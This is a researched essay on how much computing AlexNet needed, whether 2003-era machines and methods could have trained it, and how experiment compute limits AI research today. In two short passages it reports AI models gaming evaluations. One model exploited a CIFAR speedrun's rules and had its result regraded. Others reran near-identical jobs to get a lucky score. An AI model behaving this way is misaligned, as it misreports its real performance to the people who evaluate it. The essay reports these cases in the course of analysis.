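Even 1.2 million images were not really enough to prevent overfitting. Their labels take 10 bits each, or 1.5 MB in all, and according to the AlexNet slides the network "overfits a lot". To reduce this, the team used dropout and trained on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels and their mirror images. A patch can start at about 32 positions in each direction, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every image. These versions are very similar, so they teach the network to ignore an object's exact position, but patches from a photo of one cat don't show it what other cats look like. Patches and mirror images would also have helped with 30,000 images, but they could not have supplied the variety of a larger set.

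A faster computer alone would therefore not have produced AlexNet's result in 2004. Training for 90 epochs on a collection of 30,000 images means processing 2.7 million images, a fortieth of the number in AlexNet's training run. A well-programmed 3 GHz Pentium 4 could have done this in about three weeks. Training longer on the same images would mainly have helped the network memorise them.

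## How much less computing would the job have needed with later knowledge?

A group with only the knowledge of 2003 would have needed roughly three times as much arithmetic as Krizhevsky used to train a network of AlexNet's size, and the result would have been less accurate. A group with the knowledge of 2019 could have matched AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the arithmetic he used. In theory, a single 3 GHz Pentium 4 could have done that much arithmetic in under three weeks.

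### What a researcher knew in 2003

In 1989 LeCun trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 weights and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Max pooling, the type of pooling AlexNet uses, dates from the early 1990s. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recommended adding distorted copies of the training images.

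The other main ingredients came later. Jarrett and colleagues tried an activation function similar to AlexNet's in 2009, and Nair and Hinton introduced the rectified linear units that AlexNet uses in 2010. Hinton's group published dropout in 2012, the year of the contest. The table lists the effects reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Changes in error refer to the top-5 rate.

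| Ingredient | Published | Effect in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with backpropagation | 1989 | Not measured separately |
| Max pooling | Early 1990s | Overlapping the pooled areas cut the error by 0.3 points |
| Shifted, mirrored or distorted images | By 2003 | Substantial overfitting without them |
| Rectified linear units | 2009–2010 | Training several times faster |
| Normalisation across filters | 2012 (a similar method in 2009) | Cut the error by 1.2 points |
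| Dropout | 2012 | Substantial overfitting without it, but twice as many training steps |

Rectified units saved the most computing. Earlier networks usually used tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. On the flat parts, changing a unit's input barely changes its output, so it barely changes the error either, and training hardly adjusts the weights. A rectified unit has a constant slope for all positive inputs, so large positive inputs do not cause this problem.

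The sixfold speedup that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported comes from a test on CIFAR-10. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with each function, chose the step size that made each version learn fastest, did nothing to prevent overfitting, and compared how long each took to reach 25% error on the training images. They add that the ratio depends on the network's design, but that rectified units are consistently several times faster. They write that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet if they had used the older functions.

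Someone in 2003 would therefore have paid about six times as much for using tanh, but would have saved half the training steps by not having dropout:

4.7 × 10^17 × 6 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations

With a well-written program, this would have taken over six years on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. The cluster of 64 Pentium 4s would have taken about seven weeks, using the faster way of dividing the network. An 8800 GTX would have taken nearly five months. The estimate for that card also assumes the knowledge of 2003, because rectified units and dropout were not yet in use when it came out.

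This estimate is rough because the factor of six comes from a small network and measures how fast it fitted its training images, not how fast it learned to label new ones. If tanh had slowed AlexNet only threefold, the total would have been 7 × 10^17 operations, or a little over three years on the Pentium 4.

The loss of accuracy is harder to estimate. Leaving out the normalisation and the overlapping pooling would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, if the two effects add together. A single AlexNet beat the contest's runner-up by eight points, so it could have lost another 6.5 points from the lack of dropout and still matched the runner-up. The AlexNet paper does not report how much accuracy is lost without dropout. A researcher in 2003 could have limited overfitting by making the fully connected layers smaller or stopping the training early. Averaging several networks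 would also have helped, but would have taken several times as much computing.

Not knowing to use rectified units would have added more computing than any other gap in a 2003 researcher's knowledge, and it was also the easiest gap to fill. A rectified unit is simpler to program than a tanh unit and quicker to compute. Using it would have cut the estimated computing from 1.4 × 10^18 operations to about 2.4 × 10^17, half of AlexNet's total, though the network would still have lacked dropout's protection against overfitting.

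### What seven years of research saved

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much arithmetic later networks needed to match AlexNet. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of a freely available copy of AlexNet. The copy's 20.9% error was a little worse than the original's 18.2%, partly because Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the original's predictions over ten patches of each test image. The copy would still have won the 2012 contest.

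Hernandez and Brown trained most of the later networks themselves, using public code and its recommended settings. They noted how many epochs each network took to reach the target and multiplied that by the number of images and the arithmetic per image. The most efficient was EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, whose designers supplied the number of epochs:

4 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.39 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 operations

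The same formula gives 5.3 × 10^17 for AlexNet, 44 times as much. This is higher than the figure of 4.7 × 10^17 because Hernandez and Brown count slightly more images and multiply-adds. Dividing the lower figure by 44 gives 1.1 × 10^16. Over the seven years, the arithmetic required halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made the same amount of arithmetic 11 times cheaper.

The table shows the networks that held the record in turn. A factor below one means the network needed more arithmetic per image than AlexNet.

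| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in arithmetic per image | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Newer networks did not always need less arithmetic. VGG-11, also from 2014, needed 38% more than AlexNet to reach the target, although it was more accurate when fully trained.

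Hernandez and Brown credit the savings to five developments:

- Batch normalisation rescales each filter's outputs so that their average and spread stay steady over a minibatch. The 2015 paper that introduced it reported reaching an earlier network's accuracy with 14 times less arithmetic.
- Residual connections add a group of layers' input to its output, so that corrections can reach the early layers of a deep network without fading.
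- Sparse filters take input from only some of the previous layer's channels.
- Matching a network's size to the target accuracy saves arithmetic too. Shrinking ResNet-50 made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.
- In architecture search, a program tries out many designs and keeps the best. EfficientNet, which came from such a search, was 1.8 times as efficient as the best ShuffleNet.

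They ran few experiments to separate these effects and relied largely on what each network's designers said had helped. The factors also overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total.

The factor of 44 depends partly on how it is measured. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the factor would have been 30 if its designers had stopped there. The step size mattered even more. At first, many of the later networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the program cut the step size to a tenth. When Hernandez and Brown reduced the step size gradually instead, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold. The later networks' settings were meant to give the best final accuracy, so tuning them to reach AlexNet's level quickly could have saved more computing.

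### Running the efficient networks on old machines

If the old machines had run every network at the same utilisation, one run to AlexNet's accuracy would have taken these times:

| Machine | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | EfficientNet-b0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, 1 GHz (2000) | 11 years | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| Pentium 4, 3 GHz (2003) | 2.2 years | 6 months | 18 days |
| 8800 GTX (2006) | 48 days | 11 days | 1 day |
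| Four-core Core 2 (2007) | 4–6 months | 4–6 weeks | 3–4 days |
| GTX 280 (2008) | 27 days | 6 days | 15 hours |

The last column is too optimistic. Many of EfficientNet's filters cover only one channel, so they do 9 or 25 multiply-adds for each output, compared with 1,200 in AlexNet's second layer. That saves arithmetic, but the processor still has to write every output to memory and read it back.

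EfficientNet-b0's convolutions produce about 6.7 million outputs per image, according to the published layer sizes. That is ten times as many as all of AlexNet's layers produce, and they occupy 27 MB. If the program moves each output between processor and memory a dozen times during the forward and backward passes, a plausible count when batch normalisation is included, the transfers would take 0.27 seconds per image at the 1.2 GB per second that Warren and colleagues measured on their Pentium 4s. Adding this to the roughly 0.35 seconds of arithmetic would lengthen the run from 18 days to about five weeks. Careful programming could avoid some of the traffic by taking a small part of the image through several layers while it was still in the cache.

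Measurements on current chips also show that a network's speed advantage depends on the hardware. *Beyond MACs* (2026), a paper on designing image networks for actual speed instead of low multiply-add counts, compares its largest base model with another network, FastViT-SA36. The paper's model processed nearly three times as many images per second on a graphics card, but was only 36% faster on a small Nvidia board for embedded devices and 67% faster on an ARM processor.

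EfficientNet's 5.3 million weights, with their gradients and momentum, take up only 64 MB, compared with 732 MB for AlexNet. But with minibatches of 256, the size that Hernandez and Brown used for most networks, the convolutions' outputs alone would fill 6.9 GB, far more than a 32-bit program can address. AlexNet's program could process a minibatch in small pieces without changing the result. Doing this with EfficientNet would change the result, because batch normalisation uses averages that depend on which images the program processes together. The program could instead discard most of the outputs and recalculate them in the backward pass, which would add about a third to the arithmetic.

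GoogLeNet would have suited the old machines better. It uses ordinary dense filters, which unroll into large matrix multiplications, and the original design has no batch normalisation, so a program could split minibatches freely. With what was known in 2014, one GTX 280 from 2008 could have trained a network to AlexNet's accuracy in about six days, the time Krizhevsky's two newer cards took to train AlexNet. A four-core PC from 2007 could have done it in four to six weeks.

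### Image training since 2019

Hernandez and Brown's comparison stops in 2019, and a broader estimate suggests that progress may have been faster than they found. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and concluded that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance every nine months, which would be a factor of about 650 over seven years. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, and halving every 25 months would give a factor of only 10. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months falls well inside that interval, and it is more useful for AlexNet because they measured the computing needed to reach AlexNet's own accuracy.

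By 2026, researchers routinely trained ImageNet networks in studies on other subjects. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 for 20 epochs in 15 hours on a single Nvidia L40S card. At Hernandez and Brown's count of 3.86 billion multiply-adds per image, that is about 5.9 × 10^17 operations, slightly more than the AlexNet run. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, ResNet-50 reached AlexNet's accuracy in eight epochs, so most of a run like this goes towards raising accuracy above that level.

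Recipes that need less computing are also in common use. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026), a study of how to choose training data, starts from a public recipe that trains the smaller ResNet-18 for 16 epochs. At AlexNet's image size, that would take about 2.1 × 10^17 operations, less than half of AlexNet's total. The study's own runs used between one and four million image presentations, compared with AlexNet's 108 million. But they trained on only 5% to 20% of ImageNet, so they are not a way to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less computing.

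People compete to train a network on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible, and training now takes under two seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to beat the 1.98-second record using AI models. Anthropic's Fable cut the time to 1.828 seconds by shrinking the images, while two other models found no improvement. Some of Fable's apparent gains came from exploiting the rules of the test, and people had to regrade its solution. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 pixels square, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

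### Modern networks on vintage machines

Hobbyists have tested what later knowledge makes possible on old hardware, though with much smaller networks than AlexNet. *ATTN/11*, by dbrll, describes training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. The network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Training took five and a half minutes, as Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) also reported.

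The first version, written in Fortran, would have needed an estimated 6.5 hours. It took 1,500 training steps at about 15 seconds each. Giving each part of the network its own step size cut the number of steps to 600. The final version, in assembly language, needed 350 steps of just under a second. Taking fewer steps made training about 4 times as fast, and faster code made it another 16 times as fast.

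The computer's 32 KB of memory also limited the design. dbrll rejected Adam, a popular modern method that adjusts the step size for each weight, because it would have tripled the memory needed for the weights. The machine represented fractions as integers, mostly with 16 bits, but kept a 32-bit copy of each weight so that very small changes could accumulate. The ATI graphics cards of 2004 lost small changes to rounding, so a group training on them might have used a similar method.

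EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports how fast a Pentium II, an Intel processor from the late 1990s, ran language models that had already been trained. A model with 15 million weights produced about one token (a word or part of a word) per second. At two operations per weight, that is about 0.03 GFLOP/s, far below what a Pentium III reached with a tuned library a few years later. For each token, the processor had to fetch every weight from memory for a single multiply-add, a problem that minibatches solve in training.

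### Could small experiments have found the savings?

A researcher in 2003 would have had to discover the methods of 2019 using computers available at the time. That would have been possible only if the better methods also gave better results in small experiments.

The best evidence comes from language models. An earlier estimate was that better training methods cut the computing they needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed one innovation at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two each. Together with the switch from older networks, the innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the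 separate savings would have given 21.7, so the gains overlapped considerably.

Most of the improvement depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language network before it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that all the innovations together reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 3,360. They estimate a factor of only about 20 for a training run of 10^16 operations.

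They conclude that important innovations can be hard to recognise in small experiments, and that some might make a small network worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress has favoured large training runs, and models an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until there is enough computing to use them.

Gundlach and colleagues' results should be applied to AlexNet with caution, because they studied text and extrapolated their largest factors from small experiments. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Hernandez and Brown measured their factor of 44 on runs of 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 operations, so those savings were real at AlexNet's scale. But it is uncertain whether anyone could have found them with the much smaller networks that vision researchers used in 2003.

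Replacing tanh with rectified units made little difference on its own in a modern copy of LeCun's 1989 digit network, but it made Krizhevsky and colleagues' small four-layer network train six times faster on CIFAR-10. The object recogniser that LeCun and colleagues published in 2004 worked on larger images than CIFAR-10's and could have trained in a few hours on one PC. An experiment of that size would probably have been enough to show that rectified units were better, if someone had thought of trying them.

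Lowering the step size gradually would also have taken little computing to test. Researchers would have been less likely to discover batch normalisation and residual connections, because these help most in networks with many more layers than anyone was training on images in 2003. Later designs also depend on them. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it learned nothing, although they suspect that carefully chosen initial weights would have helped. A researcher who thought of ShuffleNet's sparse filters before batch normalisation might have tested them and dropped the idea.

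EfficientNet would have been the hardest design to find. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, notes that the factor of 44 counts only the final training run, and that architecture search widens the gap between the computing needed for that run and the computing needed to develop the network. A Pentium 4 that needed five weeks to train the finished design could not have trained the many candidates that the search rejected.

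## How many training runs would the research have needed?

Krizhevsky probably used the equivalent of 10 to 60 full training runs to arrive at AlexNet, though nobody published a count. The lower estimate includes the seven networks combined in the contest entry and at least three more for the comparisons with simplified versions in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The upper estimate is about how many six-day runs his two graphics cards could have completed in the year he spent retraining the network, and they may not have been busy all that time.

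One training run would have been enough for a group that already had the finished design. Nobody had it in 2003, so a group would have had to find it by training many networks that turned out to be worse.

### How two groups reached their final networks

Before he worked on ImageNet, Krizhevsky wrote *cuda-convnet*, a program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, and used it on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. In 2011, according to Hsu, Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet, and Krizhevsky extended the program to use more than one card.

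*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) shows how far Krizhevsky, one of its co-authors, had got a few months before the contest. The paper introduced dropout and tested it on an ImageNet network whose first guess was wrong for 42.4% of the 2010 contest's test images. The final AlexNet got 37.5% wrong on the same test. An abstract on the conference's website, which apparently describes a version in between, gives an error rate of 39.7% and a network of 500,000 units instead of 650,000.

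The July network was also more complicated than AlexNet. Many of its filters took input from a random selection of the previous layer's channels, and its second layer received a smaller copy of the photograph as well as the first layer's output. Krizhevsky later dropped both features, and the simpler network did better.

Trials like this took less computing time than the final run. The July network trained in four days on one GTX 580, or two days without dropout, while AlexNet needed about 11 days of card time. Hinton and colleagues say they chose their designs by comparing "a large number of different architectures" on images held back from training. Other settings needed only a few short attempts. For the step size, they used the largest power of ten that made the error fall. For the initial weights, they tried different spreads until the network began to learn.

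ICSI's speech researchers in Berkeley worked in much the same way in 1998. Ellis describes six months of work, with "scores of trainings" and hundreds of decodes (tests in which the whole system turned speech into words). One chart plots 523 error rates recorded between June and early November. The group varied the size of the network, the amount of speech, the sound features it fed in, the labels, the pronunciation dictionary and the language model.

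Most of these trials were small. ICSI chose its sound features using the size of network that trained in four days, not the one that took 21. One set of features had the lowest error on its own, 36.7%, and 31.1% when combined with a network from Cambridge. Another set had an error of 39.4% on its own but the lowest combined error, 29.9%. A small trial that measured only the networks' separate errors would have picked the wrong features for the combined system.

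### Multiplying the run times

The table multiplies the estimated time for one AlexNet run by 10, 30 and 100. For the pairs of graphics cards from 2006 and 2008, it assumes each card trains a separate network, so each pair finishes two runs in the time one card takes to finish one.

| Hardware | Average time per run | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3 GHz Pentium 4 (2003) | 2.2 years | 22 years | 66 years | 220 years |
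| 64 Pentium 4s, pooling all weights (2003) | 52 days | 17 months | 4.3 years | 14 years |
| 64 Pentium 4s, splitting the fully connected layers (2003) | 17 days | 6 months | 17 months | 4.7 years |
| Two 8800 GTX cards (2006) | 24 days | 8 months | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| Two GTX 280 cards (2008) | 14 days | 4–5 months | 13 months | 3.7 years |
| Krizhevsky's two GTX 580 cards | 5.5 days | 2 months | 5–6 months | 18 months |

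We can call a project practical if it can complete the equivalent of 30 runs in two years, about as long as a doctoral student could spend on one risky idea. In 2003, a single Pentium 4 could have finished, or nearly finished, one run in that time, so it could have trained the network but was far too slow for the research. Even the four-core Core 2 of 2007 would have needed 10 to 15 years for 30 runs.

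A group with an ordinary budget could not have completed 30 runs in two years until 2007, when CUDA was released and two 8800 GTX cards would have been just about enough. By the summer of 2008, the GTX 280 had cut the time to 13 months. A group with $105,000 for a cluster could have met the two-year standard in 2003, but only if it had also thought of splitting the fully connected layers among the machines. With the plain program, it would have completed about 14 runs in that time.

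The earliest practical year depends on the number of runs. If ten were enough, even the plain cluster program would have been practical in 2003. If the project needed 100, two cards of 2008 would have been too slow, but a group could have bought eight 8800 GTX cards and four PCs to hold them for about $8,000 that year. These would have completed the 100 runs in 20 months without needing to exchange data between cards.

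Running trials side by side can lower the average time per run, but it leaves fewer chances to learn from one result before designing the next trial. Sixty-four Pentium 4s could each have trained a separate AlexNet, without any fast network between them, and produced 64 results after 2.2 years. That is an average of 13 days per run, better than either cluster program in the table, but the group would have had to choose all 64 designs before seeing any results. The eight graphics cards would have produced a new set of results every 48 days, giving the group about 12 chances to learn from the last set in 20 months, whereas Krizhevsky could revise his design every six days.

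### When waiting is faster than starting

A researcher facing 66 years of computing would have finished sooner by waiting for a faster machine. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona calculated how long to wait, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

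Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months and then buys a computer at the same price, the new machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast. The job will finish after

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The first term is the wait and the second is the computing. Waiting a little longer adds to the first and shortens the second. To find the best wait, set the derivative of T with respect to s to zero:

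1 − N × (ln 2 ÷ 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 0

The constant 18 ÷ ln 2 is about 26 months. Writing it as c, the best wait is

s = c × ln(N ÷ c)

If N is less than 26 months, the logarithm is negative and the researcher should start at once. If N is larger, waiting helps, because a month's wait makes the computer about 1/26 faster and so saves roughly N/26 months of computing, which is more than the month lost. After the best wait, the remaining computation always takes 26 months, however large the job was. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a researcher with a 41.2-month job can take a year off, buy a new computer, and still finish more than three months earlier than by starting immediately.

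| Job on a single PC | Time if started at once | Best wait | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, Pentium III (2000) | 11 years | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| One run, Pentium 4 (2003) | 2.2 years | almost none | 2.2 years |
| 10 runs, Pentium 4 (2003) | 22 years | 5 years | 7.2 years |
| 30 runs, Pentium 4 (2003) | 66 years | 7.4 years | 9.6 years |
| 100 runs, Pentium 4 (2003) | 220 years | 10 years | 12.2 years |
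| One run, four-core Core 2 (2007) | 4–6 months | none | 4–6 months |

By this rule, 2003 was the first year when it made sense to start a single run on a PC. Someone with a Pentium III in 2000 should have waited until about the end of 2003. PCs actually improved slightly faster than the rate assumed in the rule, since the run would already have taken only 26 months on a Pentium 4 from 2003.

Under the rule, someone planning a project of 30 runs in early 2003 should wait until the middle of 2010 to start and expect to finish in the second half of 2012. AlexNet won its contest that autumn, but the match is mostly luck, because a project of 10 runs would have finished in 2010 and one of 100 in 2015. Krizhevsky's machine also got most of its speed from graphics cards, which did not improve at the steady rate the rule assumes. The 8800 GTX came out about three and a half years after the 3 GHz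 Pentium 4 and was about 17 times as fast, whereas doubling every 18 months would have made it five times as fast.

Other scientists took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 work on the vibrations of stars, repeats it as guidance for planning large calculations. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since its author's group finished a specialised parallel computer. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

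The rule is too strict for neural networks in one way, because it assumes that the researcher buys only one computer and starts training from scratch. A training program can save the network's weights and continue on another machine. A Pentium III started in 2000 would have done about 27% of the AlexNet run by 2003. A new Pentium 4 could then have finished the rest in 19 months, seven months sooner than if it had started from the beginning.

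The rule also assumes that the whole job is known in advance, but in research, early results determine which later runs are worth doing. A group that waited until 2010 would have had a fast computer but no experience from failed trials, and it might have spent its first year learning what a group that started earlier had already found out with smaller networks.

### Could small trials have pointed the way?

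If most of the trials could have been small, 30 full runs is too many. Krizhevsky's own habits support this. The page for *cuda-convnet* lists how long the program took to reach various error rates on CIFAR-10. Scaling those times by the machines' estimated speeds on AlexNet gives the last two columns:

| Error on CIFAR-10 | Krizhevsky's program | 8800 GTX (2006) | 3 GHz Pentium 4 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
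| 26% | 80 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 18% | 20 minutes | 1.5 hours | 1 day |
| 13% | 25 minutes | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| 11% | 75 minutes | 5.5 hours | 4 days |

If he timed the program on a GTX 580, as the scaling assumes, a student with a Pentium 4 could have tested an idea overnight and trained a good small network in less than a week. CIFAR-10 did not exist in 2003, but a collection of 60,000 pictures is only a twentieth the size of AlexNet's training set. Checking the candidate images would have taken about 325 hours at two decisions per second.

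Even dropout, which nobody had thought of in 2003, first proved itself on a small problem. Hinton and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used since the late 1990s. The best standard network had misread 160 of the 10,000 test digits. With dropout and a limit on the size of the weights, the number fell to about 130, and randomly dropping input pixels as well brought it to about 110. Their smallest network had 1.28 million weights, and they trained it on 60,000 digits for 3,000 epochs:

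1.28 million × 6 × 60,000 × 3,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 operations

A well-programmed 3 GHz Pentium 4 could have done this in two and a half days, so the idea could have been tested in 2003 if someone had thought of it.

Small trials are a worse guide to how large a network should be. On CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the error only from 16.6% to 15.6%. On ImageNet, it lowered the first-guess error from 48.6% to 42.4%. The ImageNet network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly without it. A researcher who tried those layers first would have seen worse results and would probably have given up on them. A researcher had to try the layers and dropout together to find the improvement.

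Training on a tenth of ImageNet would have had the same weakness. Using 120,000 images cuts the arithmetic to a tenth, which would take 80 days on a Pentium 4 or five days on an 8800 GTX. But AlexNet has about 500 weights for each of those images, compared with 51 per image for the full set, so it would have overfitted even more. In a single trial at this size, a smaller network would probably have done better.

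A group would have learned much more from several trials of different sizes than from one. Ellis's slides include a chart of networks with 500 to 4,000 hidden units, trained on 9 to 74 hours of speech, with both quantities doubling at each step. If ICSI trained all 16 combinations, they took about as much arithmetic in total as its single network with 8,000 units and 142 hours. Errors kept falling as size and data grew together, so the group had good reason to expect that three weeks of training on the largest network would reduce them further. A vision group could have trained AlexNet on a tenth, a fifth and two-fifths of the images with a total of 70% of the arithmetic needed for one full run.

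A careful group might have planned its computing like this:

| Trials | Cost of each, in full runs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 on a collection like CIFAR-10, at 75 minutes of GTX 580 time | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10 on a tenth of ImageNet | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 on all of ImageNet | 1 | 3 |
| All trials | | 5 |

This is a sixth of the 30 runs assumed earlier. Two 8800 GTX cards could have done the work in four months. The 2003 cluster could have done it in three months with the fully connected layers split, or nine with the plain program. A four-core PC from 2007 would have needed about two years. A single Pentium 4 would still have needed 11 years, including over six for the three full runs, so using small trials would not have made the cheapest option practical.

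The plan is optimistic, since it leaves only three attempts to fix problems that appear at full size. But a present-day example suggests that the general approach works. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* traces Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights, to a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it cut training time by 21%.

Small trials could have guided a group's own work without convincing other researchers. In 2011, a convolutional network by Cireşan and colleagues won four image recognition contests. Hsu writes that these results, on smaller datasets than ImageNet, did not change the field of computer vision. A group with excellent results on small pictures in 2005 would probably have had the same reception, and would have needed a full training run to convince other researchers.

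### Computing for experiments in present-day AI research

AI companies now face the same question at a much larger scale. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company could quickly have millions of researchers, but it would not have millions of times as many chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data, and the computing needed to train and run the AI systems.

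Experiments already take up most of the computing that goes into research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs | R&D spending ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |
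| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

A final run here is one that produces a released model. The rest of the money pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are based on their stock market filings. For OpenAI, Epoch AI combined press reports of its spending with estimates of what each released model cost to train. The largest training run was GPT-4.5's, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months.

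The ratios in the last column are somewhat similar to the number of full-run equivalents in AlexNet's history, but they compare spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs and time spent waiting, so their share of the arithmetic is smaller than their share of the spending. The pattern may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

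Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's does not, and they consider the evidence inconclusive. A group given the finished AlexNet design in 2003 would have been an extreme case of the same effect. It would have needed one training run, while a group without the design would have needed between five and several dozen.

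Whether more researchers can make up for a lack of computing depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2, a company responds to a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing by using 2% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, researchers and computing are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed stock eventually holds progress back however many researchers there are.

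Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from hiring and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two estimates point in opposite directions. The first, based on the raw amount of computing used for research, is 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing. The second, based on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

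The two models give different results because the price of an operation fell relative to wages, while the price of an experiment near the largest size rose. The largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The first model is more accurate if researchers can always learn what they need from small experiments. The second allows for some extrapolation from small experiments but assumes that researchers do not get better at it over time. AI researchers that did get better at it would be less limited by computing than the second model implies.

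The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training, in every year. The estimates would not change if the true ratio was different but constant. If it varied over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. With another method, σ fell below the dividing line, to 0.89.

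Direct tests of AI models as researchers suggest that computing power is not yet their main problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics card time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by reusing earlier methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models spent some of their computing time on nearly identical runs so that one would eventually score better by chance, which Fable 5 described as fishing for better results.

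Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that research is limited by carrying out ideas as well as by having them. This was one task, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* relies on only two case studies. The models are also improving fast, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found by testing publicly available ones for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If that makes research labour plentiful, computing for experiments could become scarcer than labour.

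AlexNet's history offers some support for both of Whitfill and Wu's models. Careful planning might have cut the number of full runs from 30 to five, substituting labour for computing. But planning could not have eliminated the last few full runs, each of which would have taken 2.2 years on a Pentium 4. Better methods, like those found in later research, could have shortened these runs, although some of those methods are hard to discover with small networks.

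AlexNet alone cannot show which effect is stronger today. It is well known because it worked, and nobody has counted the similar projects that used as many runs and failed. Krizhevsky's two gaming cards also cost far less than a year of his time, whereas OpenAI spent billions of dollars on computing for research. Estimating σ requires many projects in which the relative price of labour and computing varied.
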